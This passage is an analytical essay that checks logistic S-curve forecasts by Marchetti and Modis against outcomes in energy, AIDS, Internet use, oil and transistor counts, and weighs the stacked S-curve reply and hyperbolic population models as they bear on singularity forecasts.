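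When he later fitted lengths of track and wire instead of shares, he had to estimate the ceilings, which he called "a tricky job" for a curve only half complete. Italian railways needed three successive logistics, with ceilings of 10,000, 6,000 and 8,000 kilometers, so someone who fitted only the first would have expected less than half of the total. American telegraph lines never reached the 3 million miles of wire that his curve implied, which he attributed to competition. Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996) conceded in *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model* that the limits on population keep shifting, because technology changes which resources people can use.

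The success of logistic substitution therefore gives the S-curve objection little support on the question of how capable machines will become, which is what singularity forecasts are about. The IIASA method works best for forecasting how a market of a given size is divided, so it can still be useful for forecasting AI adoption. The share of firms that use AI, for example, cannot exceed 100 percent, but the systems those firms use could keep improving after every firm has one.

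## How logistic forecasts turned out

Forecasts of market shares should be among the easiest to make with a logistic curve, because the forecaster knows the ceiling in advance. Some are now old enough to check, including the energy projections that Marchetti and Nakicenovic published in 1979. Modis forecast AIDS deaths and Internet use, and returned to energy in *Forecasting energy needs with logistics* (Modis, 2019) and *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024).

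The outcomes for energy come mainly from *The Pace of Energy Transitions*, a chapter by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, and from the Statistical Review of World Energy, which BP published until 2022 and the Energy Institute has published since. The outcomes for Internet use come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), those for American oil from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), and those for solar and wind output from the think tank Ember.

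| Quantity | Made | Prediction | Outcome | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, share of world energy | 1979 | Fairly rapid phase-out | Under 24% in 2000, 26% in 2023 | Marchetti and Nakicenovic; *The Pace of Energy Transitions*; Statistical Review |
| Natural gas, share of world energy | 1979 | Dominant for the next 50 years | 24% in 2008, 23% in 2023, behind oil and coal | Same |
| Nuclear, share of world energy | 1979 | 6% in 2000, then rising | About 6% in 2000, 4% in 2023 | Marchetti and Nakicenovic; Statistical Review |
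| Oil, share of West German energy | 1979 | Almost none by 2000 | About 40% in 2000 (reunified Germany) | Same |
| AIDS, share of US deaths | Data to 1988 | Ceiling of 2.3%, nearly reached by 1994 | Followed the curve to 1995, then fell | Modis |
| Internet users, US | 2005–2012 | Ceiling of 72% | Over 90% | Modis; ITU |
| Internet users, EU | 2005–2012 | Not much above 67% | Over 90% | Same |
| Internet users, rest of world | 2005–2012 | Ceiling of 33% within ten years | At least 64% in 2024 | Same |
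| US crude oil output | 2019 | 2.9 billion barrels in 2025 | 4.8 billion in 2024 | Modis; EIA |
| Solar power overtakes wind | Data to 2020 | Around 2024 | Solar 15% behind in 2024, growing faster | Modis; Ember |

### World energy since 1979

Marchetti and Nakicenovic gave the future shares of coal, oil and gas only on charts, but the historical shares in Smil's chapter are enough to redraw two of their lines approximately. Coal supplied about 95 percent of the world's energy, excluding wood, in 1900 and 60 percent in 1950. The logarithm ln(f/(1 − f)), where f is the market share, therefore fell from 2.94 to 0.41, or by 0.051 a year. If it had kept falling at that rate, coal's share would have been 32 percent in 1973, 11 percent in 2000 and 4 percent in 2020. The actual shares were about 27, 24 and 27 percent.

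Natural gas rose from 1 percent of the world's energy supply in 1900 to 20 percent in 1970. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 50 percent in 2000. Smil notes that forecasters in the early 1980s expected gas to supply half, but by 2008 it had reached only 24 percent.

The lines had described the past well. Marchetti and Nakicenovic's figure of 100 years to go from 1 to 50 percent of the world market implies 64 years to go from 5 to 50 percent. Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades* gives 50 to 60 years for coal to make that rise. The redrawn coal line was only 5 percentage points off after 23 years of extrapolation, but it failed over the next three decades, when coal's share stopped declining.

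According to Modis, oil was the only one of the four main energy sources that behaved as projected, though it too has deviated for about fifteen years. The projections for single countries were much worse. On the 1979 curves, oil would almost vanish from Belgium and the Netherlands by 1990 and from West Germany by 2000, and its share in the European members of the OECD would be 10 percent in 2000. Marchetti and Nakicenovic found this "a bit hard to swallow" and wondered what cars would run on, suggesting methanol or hydrogen. Their doubt was justified, because cars depended on oil in a way that was not visible in the market shares, and the Belgian and Dutch curves were based on only 15 years of data.

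Nuclear power had too short a history to fit a curve to, so they chose its growth rate from construction plans, allowing for delays. This worked well for 2000. In the United States, the plans implied a nuclear share of 15 percent by 1990. The share they assumed for 2000 was 10 percent, and the actual figure was about 8. The US Atomic Energy Commission did far worse. Smil (2006) recalls in *Energy at the Crossroads* that in 1974 the commission forecast 1,200 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity for 2000, and the country built less than 7 percent of that.

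In the model, a growing source keeps growing until a newer one displaces it. A logistic curve through a nuclear share of 1 percent in 1972 and 6 percent in 2000 gives 19 percent in 2020, when the actual share was 4 percent. Later logistic forecasters made the same mistake. International Futures' *Energy Forecasts* describes a 1996 fit by Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka in which nuclear power supplies about 30 percent of the world's energy by 2050 and coal about 5 percent. They got this result even after making their assumptions about nuclear power's competitiveness less favorable.

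In 2000, Smil objected to Marchetti's view that nobody can influence the system. Modis quotes him as writing that many forces began reshaping it on a massive scale after 1973, the year of the first oil crisis. The historians Gross and Needham (2026) make a related point in *Toward a New Energy History*, where they describe Marchetti's energy systems as rising and falling like clockwork, free from outside forces such as politics. Governments had a large part in both the halt in nuclear construction and China's reliance on coal, which supports Smil's objection. However, the oil crisis cannot be the whole explanation, because Modis dates the first departures from the curves to the mid-1960s.

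### Whether coal could refute the method

When Modis updated Marchetti's chart in 2012, he saw that coal had persisted at the expense of natural gas. He blamed fast-developing countries such as China, but also the reluctance of Britain and the United States to give up coal. He wrote that the widening gap between coal's actual share and its "naturally declining trajectory" put pressure on the system, and that environmentalists would probably express this pressure.

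Under this explanation, no evidence about coal could count against the curve, because a decline would confirm it and continued use would widen the gap and increase the pressure. Modis did not say when the pressure should have reduced coal use or how large a gap would count as a failure. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, as he might have expected, but coal's share of world energy has barely changed since 2000.

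According to Modis, other supporters of the method also generally dismissed the deviations, expecting them to disappear soon, and IIASA researchers were still publishing the unchanged model in 2002. An analyst named Stewart had pointed out in 1989 that the curves were flattening.

In his 2019 paper, Modis himself gave up the curve, calling Marchetti's description of the energy market "unquestionably no longer valid". So evidence can refute a particular logistic forecast, though in this case it took about forty years. He kept the general claim that energy shares follow logistic curves and looked for a grouping of fuels that would restore the straight lines. In 2019 he combined coal with oil, and natural gas with hydroelectric power. In the later paper, he kept coal with oil but separated gas from hydroelectric power. Tessaleno Devezas and colleagues had earlier combined oil with gas, which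 restored the model only up to the mid-1970s.

Modis groups coal with oil because they pollute most, while Devezas and colleagues grouped oil with gas, arguing that the same companies extract both with similar techniques. But six energy sources can form 203 groupings, and a forecaster who searches among them after seeing the data has a good chance of finding one that gives fairly straight lines. The new lines also rest on less data than Marchetti's did. Modis projected coal and oil using only data from 2012 to 2020.

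His two papers disagree sharply about 2050.

| Share of world energy in 2050 | 2019 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Coal and oil | 56% | 30% |
| Gas and hydroelectric | 38% | 38% |
| Nuclear | 1% | 4% |
| Other renewables | 5.4% | 28% |

Modis says that BP had restated its data in exajoules, which gave significantly different results. A change in how statisticians convert wind and solar electricity into equivalent fuel can alter renewables' share, but a change of unit alone can't. Renewables start at 1.6 percent in 2025 in one paper and 10 percent in the other. In both, the ratio of renewables to everything else grows about 3.6-fold by 2050, so nearly all of the revision for renewables comes from the starting level rather than from projected growth.

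The forecast for total energy use also changed. In 2019 Modis estimated, with 90 percent confidence, that the midpoint of the world's energy curve was in 1997, plus or minus three years. With three more years of data, the estimated midpoint moved to 2005. The estimated share of the curve already complete fell from 70 to 62 percent, even though the world had used more energy in those three years than in any earlier period of that length. Estimates would be expected to shift this way if early fits underestimate the ceiling.

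### AIDS and the Internet

Modis got his best result with AIDS. In the late 1980s, when forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic, he fitted a logistic curve to AIDS deaths as a percentage of all deaths in the United States. Using data up to 1988, he obtained a ceiling of 2.3 percent. The percentage followed the curve until 1995 and then declined.

Modis credits the ceiling to society's ability to protect itself through "subconscious collective concern", but the timing of infections is a more ordinary explanation. Without treatment, AIDS usually kills about ten years after infection, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that new infections peaked in the mid-1980s. Most people who would die of AIDS by 1995 were therefore already infected when he made his forecast. His data also covered more than 40 percent of the curve, since AIDS caused about 1 percent of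 American deaths in 1988.

The later decline came with effective drug combinations, which doctors began to use widely in 1996. Because the drugs arrived just as the curve flattened, nobody can tell whether 2.3 percent would have remained the limit without them. Modis describes the decline as a downward S-curve, but nothing in the rising curve indicated that it was coming.

Modis's forecast for the Internet failed even though the curve looked nearly complete. In 2012, building on a 2005 article, he wrote that the share of people online had reached its ceiling of 72 percent in the United States and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. He thought Europeans would use the Internet somewhat less because their society accepts less change, and cited as evidence that they own fewer cars per head and never went to the moon. More than 90 percent of people in both places now use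 the Internet.

Outside the United States and the European Union, he expected the share of people online to rise from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent within ten years. The ITU estimated that 5.5 billion people were online in 2024. Even if that included everyone in the United States and the European Union, about 64 percent of people elsewhere were online.

Modis expected the 33 percent ceiling to be temporary, with a new S-curve beginning after about a decade of slow growth, once poorer countries had the necessary infrastructure. A ceiling that lasts only until the next curve begins is hard to refute, but the prediction of a slow decade was definite, and it was wrong. The main reason was smartphones, which let people go online without a computer or a fixed telephone line, so the number of potential users grew while the curve was supposed to be flattening.

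### American oil

Until 2008, American oil production followed Modis's curve closely. By then the country had produced about 80 percent of the total the curve implied. Then companies began to extract large amounts of oil from shale by fracking, and production rose steeply.

Modis called fracking a "mutation" and gave it its own curve. With fracked oil removed, the old curve still fits very well, with an uncertainty of 2.8 percent in its ceiling. Separating the two is reasonable for describing how an old extraction method declines. But a 2008 forecast of the country's total oil production based on the original curve would have been badly wrong.

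The fracking curve was 30 percent complete when he fitted it, and its midpoint fell in February 2021, give or take a year and a half. Together the two curves projected 4.1 billion barrels for 2020, close to the level when he made the forecast, and this was almost exactly right. They then projected a fall to 2.9 billion in 2025 and 1.3 billion in 2030, but output instead rose to a record 4.8 billion in 2024.

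### Solar and wind power

Several kinds of forecasters have been wrong about solar power. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra compared the growth of solar power with forecasts in successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. The agency repeatedly forecast that the amount of solar capacity added each year would soon level off or even fall, but actual additions kept rising.

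The IEA presents these projections as scenarios that follow from stated policies, and it did not derive them from logistic fits. The comparison is still relevant because people who rely on the S-curve objection can easily make the same error. Analysts knew that growth had to slow eventually, and they repeatedly projected that it would slow soon.

Smil made a similar error in generalizing from history. Carbon Commentary's *The time needed for Energy Transitions* (2016) summarizes his view, based on coal, oil and gas, as being that a new energy source can grow by at most about 9 percent a year worldwide over the long term. Solar power had already grown by about 40 percent a year for half a century. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, solar capacity then rose from about 300 gigawatts at the end of 2016 to about 1,860 at the end of 2024, and wind capacity rose from about 470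 to 1,130. Solar therefore grew by 26 percent a year and wind by 12 percent.

The percentage growth of solar power has slowed, as it must on an S-curve, but its capacity shows no sign of reaching a ceiling. In 1979 Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected solar energy to remain negligible for fifty years. Their charts included "Solfus", a hypothetical source standing for solar energy or nuclear fusion, which entered the world market around 2000. In a 1987 version of the chart, Marchetti had it reach 1 percent of the market in the mid-2020s. Solar power alone passed that level several years early.

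Forecasters who use S-curves still disagree widely about solar power in 2050. Wagenvoort expects it to supply about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year, with a 90 percent range from 13,000 to 470,000. Modis expects 200 exajoules. BP's statistics count each unit of solar electricity as roughly 2.5 units of fuel, so Modis's figure corresponds to about 22,000 terawatt-hours, which is within Wagenvoort's range but only about a quarter of his central estimate.

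The two forecasts differ even more on wind. Wagenvoort expects about 5,000 terawatt-hours, with a range from 4,000 to 17,000. Modis's forecast comes to about 1,400, less than the world's wind turbines already generate. He treats wind and solar as competitors within a separate market for renewables, where shares have to add up to 100 percent, so wind has to shrink when solar takes over that market. If wind and solar mainly replace fossil fuels instead, both can grow.

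### Why some forecasts held

Individual cases can't show how reliable the logistic curve is in general, but Wagenvoort tested it more systematically on his 120 histories of technologies that spread. He fitted several S-curves to the earlier part of each history and compared how well they forecast the rest. The asymmetric curve, whose growth slows earlier than the logistic's, forecast best and accounted for nearly 95 percent of the variation across technologies. So S-curves have predictive value for adoption, but the logistic, which Modis regards as a natural law, is not the best of them.

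Wagenvoort's sample contains only technologies that came close to completing their curves, so the test applies only to successes. He discusses nuclear energy separately as a case of outside disruption. But a forecaster looking at a technology in mid-growth doesn't know whether it will complete its curve or stall as nuclear power did.

Knowing the ceiling does not ensure an accurate forecast. Forecasts of the shares of coal and gas failed because the rates of substitution changed, even though the shares could never exceed 100 percent and forecasters had more than a century of data. Fitting the curve late in the process helps, as it did for AIDS, but it is not always enough, since Modis made his Internet forecast when the American curve seemed complete.

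Accurate logistic forecasts seem to depend most on the limit to growth being defined the same way throughout. The number of Americans infected with HIV by 1988 could not change afterwards. But fracking expanded what counted as recoverable oil and smartphones expanded who could go online, which raised the ceilings and made those forecasts too low. Forecasters usually learn of such changes only after they have happened.

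Any list of hits and misses also depends on who compiles it. Marchetti and Nakicenovic published only some of their roughly 300 cases, choosing them mainly for teaching. Critics also choose which cases to include. RenewEconomy objected to a list of failed forecasts for renewable energy because several entries, including Google's 2008 plan for clean power by 2030, described what was feasible rather than predicting what would happen.

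A forecaster can also leave out later data. In 2012 Modis argued that American society keeps deaths from car accidents near 24 per 100,000 people a year, but his chart ends around 1980. The rate has since fallen to about half that level. He attributed the decline to travelers switching from cars to airplanes, but Americans drove about twice as many miles in 2019 as in 1980.

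## Successive technologies and the stacked S-curve reply

Two of Modis's forecasts failed because fracking and smartphones opened new sources of growth just as the old ones were running out. The main reply to the S-curve objection is that this happens regularly. On this view, each technology follows an S-curve to its ceiling, but another then takes over, so the envelope curve of the whole succession stays exponential.

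### From Price to Kurzweil

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, described such successions in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), although his main argument was closer to the S-curve objection. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he found that science had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the 1660s, whether he counted scientists, journals or articles. If this continued for another century, the United States would have two scientists for every inhabitant. Price concluded that growth had to bend into an S-curve and thought it had already started to.

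Price did not expect all S-curves to level off smoothly. Some quantities, such as mineral output, swing up and down as they approach their ceiling. Sometimes a new curve starts from the old ceiling, a pattern he called "escalation". His example was the founding of universities at the end of the Middle Ages.

Price also gave a reason why escalation might become too expensive. He estimated that the number of good scientists grows as the square root of the total number of scientists, while the cost of research grows as the square of the total. Tripling the number of good scientists would therefore take 9 times as many scientists and 81 times as much money. The United States already spent about 2 percent of its national product on research, and 81 times that amount would exceed the entire national product.

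So far the bend he expected has not appeared in the number of publications. In an article excerpted by Digital Scholarship, Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim report that the number still seems to be growing exponentially, and they point to the spread of international research networks as one cause.

Technological forecasting became an organized field in the 1960s, and some forecasters began using the envelope to make forecasts. Robert Ayres, a physicist at the Hudson Institute, argued for extending the envelope instead of the current technology's curve. Specialists tend to forecast too little progress because they know the limits of their equipment but not what will replace it. Erich Jantsch described the method in *Technological Forecasting in Perspective* (1967), a survey for the OECD.

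Particle accelerators became a standard example. In *Big and Small*, Ekers (2009) describes how each type of machine gained energy exponentially until it reached a ceiling and another type replaced it. The envelope of these curves rose ten-billion-fold in the 60 years after 1930, doubling every 1.8 years. Growth has since been far slower. The Large Hadron Collider raised its collision energy from 7 to 13.6 trillion electronvolts between 2010 and 2022. Some versions of the plot in effect square these energies, but even then the gain is less than fourfold, whereas the old trend would have given about a hundredfold.

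Ekers, a radio astronomer, suggests that any field that stopped growing exponentially has died out, so all active fields are still in their exponential phase. He offers this as a simplification, but if it is even roughly true, it weakens the evidence for the reply, because a search among active fields will mostly find envelopes that have not flattened yet.

Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to computing. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* lists the five technologies on his chart: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar rose through all five. The trend also began decades before anyone noticed it, so it can't have started as a target the industry set for itself. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next.

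Five technologies provide only four handovers, and most of the growth did not depend on a handover. By Kurzweil's doubling times, computing per dollar doubled about 21 times between 1910 and 1966 and at least 33 times between 1966 and 2024, and nearly all of the later growth occurred with integrated circuits. A defender could count more handovers by dividing the integrated circuit into several shorter technologies. *Transcending Moore's Law* (steve.blog, 2009), by the investor Steve Jurvetson, gives the type of transistor now used in most chips its own S-curve. But the number of handovers then depends on how finely the observer divides the record.

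### Adding up the curves

Suppose that a new technology arrives every T years and that each one adds a logistic curve to the total. If the curve with number k has ceiling Mₖ and its inflection point at time kT, the total is

X(t) = Σ Mₖ/(1 + e^(−r(t − kT))).

Let each ceiling be q times the one before. Once the sequence has run for a while, moving forward by T years gives the same set of curves, each q times as high, so

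X(t + T) = q·X(t).

The total then grows exponentially, apart from small ripples, and doubles every T·ln 2/ln q years. Each curve flattens completely, but the envelope doesn't.

The result changes if the ceilings follow a different pattern. In the table below, the first technology has a ceiling of 100 and reaches its inflection point in year 10, a new technology follows every 20 years, and r is 40 percent a year.

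| Year | Each ceiling 4 times the last | Equal ceilings | Each ceiling half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 105 | 100 | 99 |
| 40 | 522 | 200 | 150 |
| 60 | 2,186 | 300 | 175 |
| 80 | 8,846 | 400 | 187 |
| 100 | 35,484 | 500 | 194 |

If each new technology's ceiling is four times the previous one's, the total eventually doubles every ten years. If the ceilings are equal, the total grows in a straight line, so its percentage growth keeps falling. If each ceiling is half the previous one, the total approaches 200 but never passes it, even if new technologies keep arriving forever.

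Growth depends on the timing of new technologies as much as on the height of their ceilings. If the ceilings still quadruple but each wait for a new technology is twice as long as the last, the total grows only as the square of time. If each wait is half as long as the last, infinitely many technologies arrive within 40 years of the first, and the envelope has a mathematical singularity.

For many measures of performance, the conditions are stricter because a new technology replaces the old one instead of adding to it. A jet's speed, for example, is not added to that of a propeller plane. The envelope is then the highest curve at any given time, so a successor with the same ceiling as its predecessor does not raise the overall ceiling.

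The reply therefore assumes what it has to show, namely that the next technology will arrive on time and raise the ceiling by a similar factor. Past handovers are some evidence for this. After four successes in four attempts, Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge of the odds, gives the next handover a five-in-six chance of success, but gives only an even chance that the next five all succeed. Those odds are too high if people noticed computing because it had kept growing.

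The wait for the next technology can be long. Ekers mentions the Antikythera mechanism, a geared bronze device from about 80 BC that calculated the motions of the Moon and planets. The technology then disappeared for a millennium.

### Modis's larger S-curve

Modis answered in 2012 that the envelope is an S-curve too. In his view, logistic growth is fractal, meaning that a large S-curve consists of smaller ones, which may contain smaller ones still. His examples are the stable chemical elements, which were discovered in four waves over three centuries, and the Italian railways, which grew in three waves.

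He also proposed a way to find the ceiling of the envelope without measuring its height. When he divided a large logistic curve into small ones, the life cycles of the small curves grew longer up to the middle of the large curve and shorter after it. Anyone who knows how product life cycles have changed in length can then look up how much of the large curve is complete. The table gives some of his values.

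| Life cycle, as a fraction of the longest | Envelope complete, if cycles are lengthening | Envelope complete, if cycles are shortening |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.41 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 13% | 87% |
| 0.17 | 3% | 97% |

Modis imagines a worker who loads boxes outside a computer factory and notices that the names on them change three times as often as before. The worker could conclude that the technology behind the products is about 87 percent exhausted.

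Kurzweil would conclude from the same boxes that progress had become three times as fast. Which reading is right depends on how much each new product improves on the last, and the names on the boxes don't show that. In Modis's construction, the improvements shrink along with the life cycles because he began with a curve that has a ceiling. If every product were instead four times as good as its predecessor while the life cycles kept getting shorter, performance would grow faster than exponentially. Yet once the cycles fell to 0.17 of the longest, the table would still put the technology at 97 percent exhausted. If the cycles stayed the same length, the table would always give 50 percent.

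The table can't show that a logistic envelope exists, only where a technology would sit on one if it did. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* (LePoire, 2015) combines nested logistic curves for life, humans and civilization into a model that reproduces accelerating growth, so a record of acceleration doesn't rule out a logistic envelope either. The chemical elements are a special case because nature contains only about 80 stable ones, so the total had to stop there.

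Modis tested his method on the Windows operating system. Windows XP had the longest life cycle, measured as the time until the next release. Vista's was 57 percent as long as XP's, and he expected Windows 7's to be 53 percent as long. From these figures he estimated that Windows technology would be between 69 and 80 percent exhausted by 2012. If XP marked the center of a symmetric curve, growth would end by the late 2020s.

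Windows 10 then lasted from July 2015 to October 2021, about a year longer than XP. By Modis's rule, the center of the curve must move to Windows 10, which puts Windows back at 50 percent and the end of its growth in the 2050s. The longest life cycle so far can only be a provisional center, because a longer one may follow. Release dates are also a doubtful measure of technical progress. With Windows 10, Microsoft began delivering new features through regular updates, which made a new version less necessary.

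### Transistors on a chip

Modis's forecast for Moore's law is easier to check. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Modis took the change as a sign that the S-curve was bending. As an intermediate step, he also cited an 18-month doubling time from Moore's colleague David House, but House was estimating chip speed, not the number of transistors.

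Moore expected three more generations of chips. Modis reasoned that growth would slow over those generations, so the number of transistors would rise less than eightfold from its 2012 level. The logistic curve in his chart reaches its ceiling by the late 2020s because he imposed that date on the fit, a constraint he considered conservative.

The largest processor in his discussion, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion transistors, and eight times that is 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, about 30 times as many as Poulson. Between those two chips, the count doubled about every 2.2 years, only slightly longer than the two years in Moore's law. Nvidia's Rubin, an AI processor of 2026, has 336 billion on two joined pieces of silicon.

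A simple exponential did better over a short period. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range.

Like Modis, experts in the chip industry expected an early end. The Technium notes that in 1978 IBM scientists gave Moore's law ten more years, and in 1988 they gave it another ten. Moore expected it to stop when chip features shrank to 250 nanometers, a size the industry passed in 1997. As Ayres would have predicted, these experts knew the obstacles but not how to get around them.

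### When one measure stalls

The clock speed of a single processor did level off. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740,000 cycles per second in 1971, and its fastest chip of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion, so speed doubled every 2.7 years on average. Faster clocks then produced more heat than a chip could get rid of. By 2024 the fastest desktop processors reached about 6.2 billion cycles per second, a 1.6-fold gain in 20 years, whereas the old trend would have given about 170-fold.

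Manufacturers switched to putting several processors on a chip and running them in parallel. This is a successor for only some tasks. If 5 percent of a calculation has to run in sequence, even an unlimited number of processors can make it at most 20 times as fast. Neural networks, which modern AI systems use, consist largely of multiplications that can run side by side, so they lose little from the change. Programs that can't be split up have gained much less speed since 2004.

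Whether the envelope flattened in 2004 therefore depends on which quantity is measured. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that versions of Moore's law have covered the number of transistors, their switching speed and the memory on a chip. In The Technium, Kelly treats such changes in what is measured as normal. Digital cameras, for example, gained pixels exponentially until buyers had enough and began to care about performance in low light. He concludes that Moore's law, suitably redefined, will never end.

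That conclusion is hard to refute, because some measure will nearly always be rising. A forecast needs a measure fixed in advance, and Kurzweil chose computing power per dollar. For the graphics processors that run most AI systems, computing power per dollar is still growing exponentially, but more slowly than he says. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), the research group Epoch AI compared 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found a doubling time of about 2.5 years, or 2.1 years for the processors common in machine learning. Kurzweil's figure is 16 months. Over ten years, doubling every 2.5 years gives a 16-fold gain, while doubling every 16 months gives a gain of about 180-fold.

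AI chips have also become faster by using shorter numbers, with 4 binary digits instead of the 32 that older chips used. This source of growth follows a small S-curve with a known limit, since every number needs at least one digit.

### The airspeed record

In 1953 the US Air Force plotted the top speeds of aircraft to plan its purchases. According to The Technium, the curve implied that machines could reach orbital speed within four years and the Moon soon after. Few experts expected a Moon landing before 2000. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

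Kelly treats the Air Force's forecast as a triumph of trend extrapolation, but it doesn't follow from the aircraft speeds he quotes. Those speeds rise from 60 kilometers an hour in 1905 to 1,215 in 1953, doubling about every 11 years. At that rate, aircraft would have reached orbital speed, about 28,000 kilometers an hour, in about 2003. The Air Force must have drawn a much steeper curve, perhaps by giving more weight to recent years or by including rockets.

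The speed record for jet aircraft has stood at about 3,530 kilometers an hour since 1976, when an American SR-71 Blackbird set it. Astral Codex Ten counts three or four generations of technology before that point, each of which reached its limits and gave way to a better one. No further generation followed, because neither economics nor regulation encouraged anyone to develop one.

Faster flight was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached about 7,270 kilometers an hour in 1967. But few customers would pay for such speeds, which is the kind of economic limit Huebner had in mind. Counting spacecraft only delays the plateau. The crew of Apollo 10 traveled at almost 40,000 kilometers an hour in 1969, and no crew has gone much faster since. If the old doubling time had held, the record would now be more than 30 times as high.

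Someone applying the stacked-curve reply to aircraft in 1960 could have cited as many successful handovers as Kurzweil can for computing, or nearly as many. They could not have foreseen the slowdown from that record, but they might have from physics, since doubling a vehicle's speed takes four times the kinetic energy, and overcoming air resistance takes more. Kelly observes that lasting exponential progress occurs mostly in technologies that work by making things smaller, where energy matters much less. For decades, making a transistor smaller also made it faster, cheaper and less power-hungry. This is a better reason to expect continued progress in computing than the succession of machines, but it applies only while components can keep shrinking. The cost of a chip factory was also rising, doubling every three years when Jurvetson wrote about it in 2004.

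### Growth faster than exponential

Like computing, storage and data transmission have each relied on a long succession of machines. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) examined storage, data transmission and calculation, measuring each with and without its cost, giving six series. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The storage data, for example, run from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks.

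They fitted a family of curves that contains the exponential as a special case:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ).

As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year until it reaches zero, at which point y is infinite. With λ at −0.1, for example, the doubling time shrinks by 25 days every year. Nagy and colleagues found a negative λ in all six series and could reject the exponential for each.

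These results are the best support for the reply, because the envelopes rose through many handovers from one technology to the next and became steeper. But they don't show that a singularity will happen. The dates at which the fitted curves become infinite were too uncertain to be useful, and Nagy and colleagues stress that performance can't become infinite, so growth of this kind has to break down. Two exponentials joined at a bend fitted the data about as well, and so did Kurzweil's double exponential. All these curves stay close together over the period of the data and diverge enormously afterward.

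Their data also makes a plateau hard to see, because they kept only record performances, and a technology that stops improving sets no more records. On a chart of airspeed made this way, the last point would be from 1976, and the fifty years without progress would not appear. They did not fit a logistic curve either.

### Which laws forecast best

Fits to past data are a weak test, so Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared the forecasts of six proposed laws in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected annual costs and production for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each year in a series, they fitted the laws to the earlier data only and checked the predictions against later costs.

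Two of the laws matter most here. Under the generalized form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time: c = B·e^(−mt). Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, cost depends on x, the total number of units produced so far: c = B·x^(−w). Each doubling of total production therefore lowers the cost by the same percentage.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction. They give similar forecasts because production tends to grow exponentially. If x grows at a rate g, Wright's law becomes c ∝ e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg.

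The comparison of the six laws shows that steady exponential improvement is common outside computing, where Kelly thought it rare. It doesn't show that exponentials forecast better than logistics, because none of the six laws was an S-curve. Such forecasts aren't always too optimistic. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a comparison for six energy technologies in which expert judgments and models based on both laws all tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

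Moore's law and Wright's law make different predictions when a market fills up. Suppose cost falls by 20 percent with every doubling of total production, and total production has been doubling every two years. If annual output then stops growing, Moore's law still predicts a 20 percent reduction every two years. Under Wright's law, the next three such reductions take 2.9, 5.8 and 11.5 years. Progress continues indefinitely but slows because sales have leveled off, even if the technology is far from a physical limit.

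## World population and economic output

Growth can slow long before reaching a physical limit, and world population is the best-documented example. For several centuries the population's percentage growth rate rose, so it grew faster than exponentially. In the 1960s the rate began to fall, even though the world was producing more food per person than before.

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal Science. They doubted that the logistic curve applies to human beings. Fruit flies in a bottle compete for food and space, so their growth rate falls as their number rises. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with its environment and grow faster. They wrote this as

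(1/N)·dN/dt = a·N^(1/k),

where N is the population and a and k are constants. When k is 1, this is the simplest hyperbolic equation. They then collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best fit was

N = 179/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

with N in billions and t in calendar years. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by 7 percent. Each doubling takes about half of the time left until 2026.87, when the formula reaches infinity.

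The margin of error for that date was 5.5 years either way. The decimal .87 covers 12 to 16 November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that the exact date was a joke (Gibbs, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026). About 8.3 billion people were alive by November 2026, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

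The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates. Growth is the average for the ten years that follow, in percent a year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 1.3 |
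| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | | |

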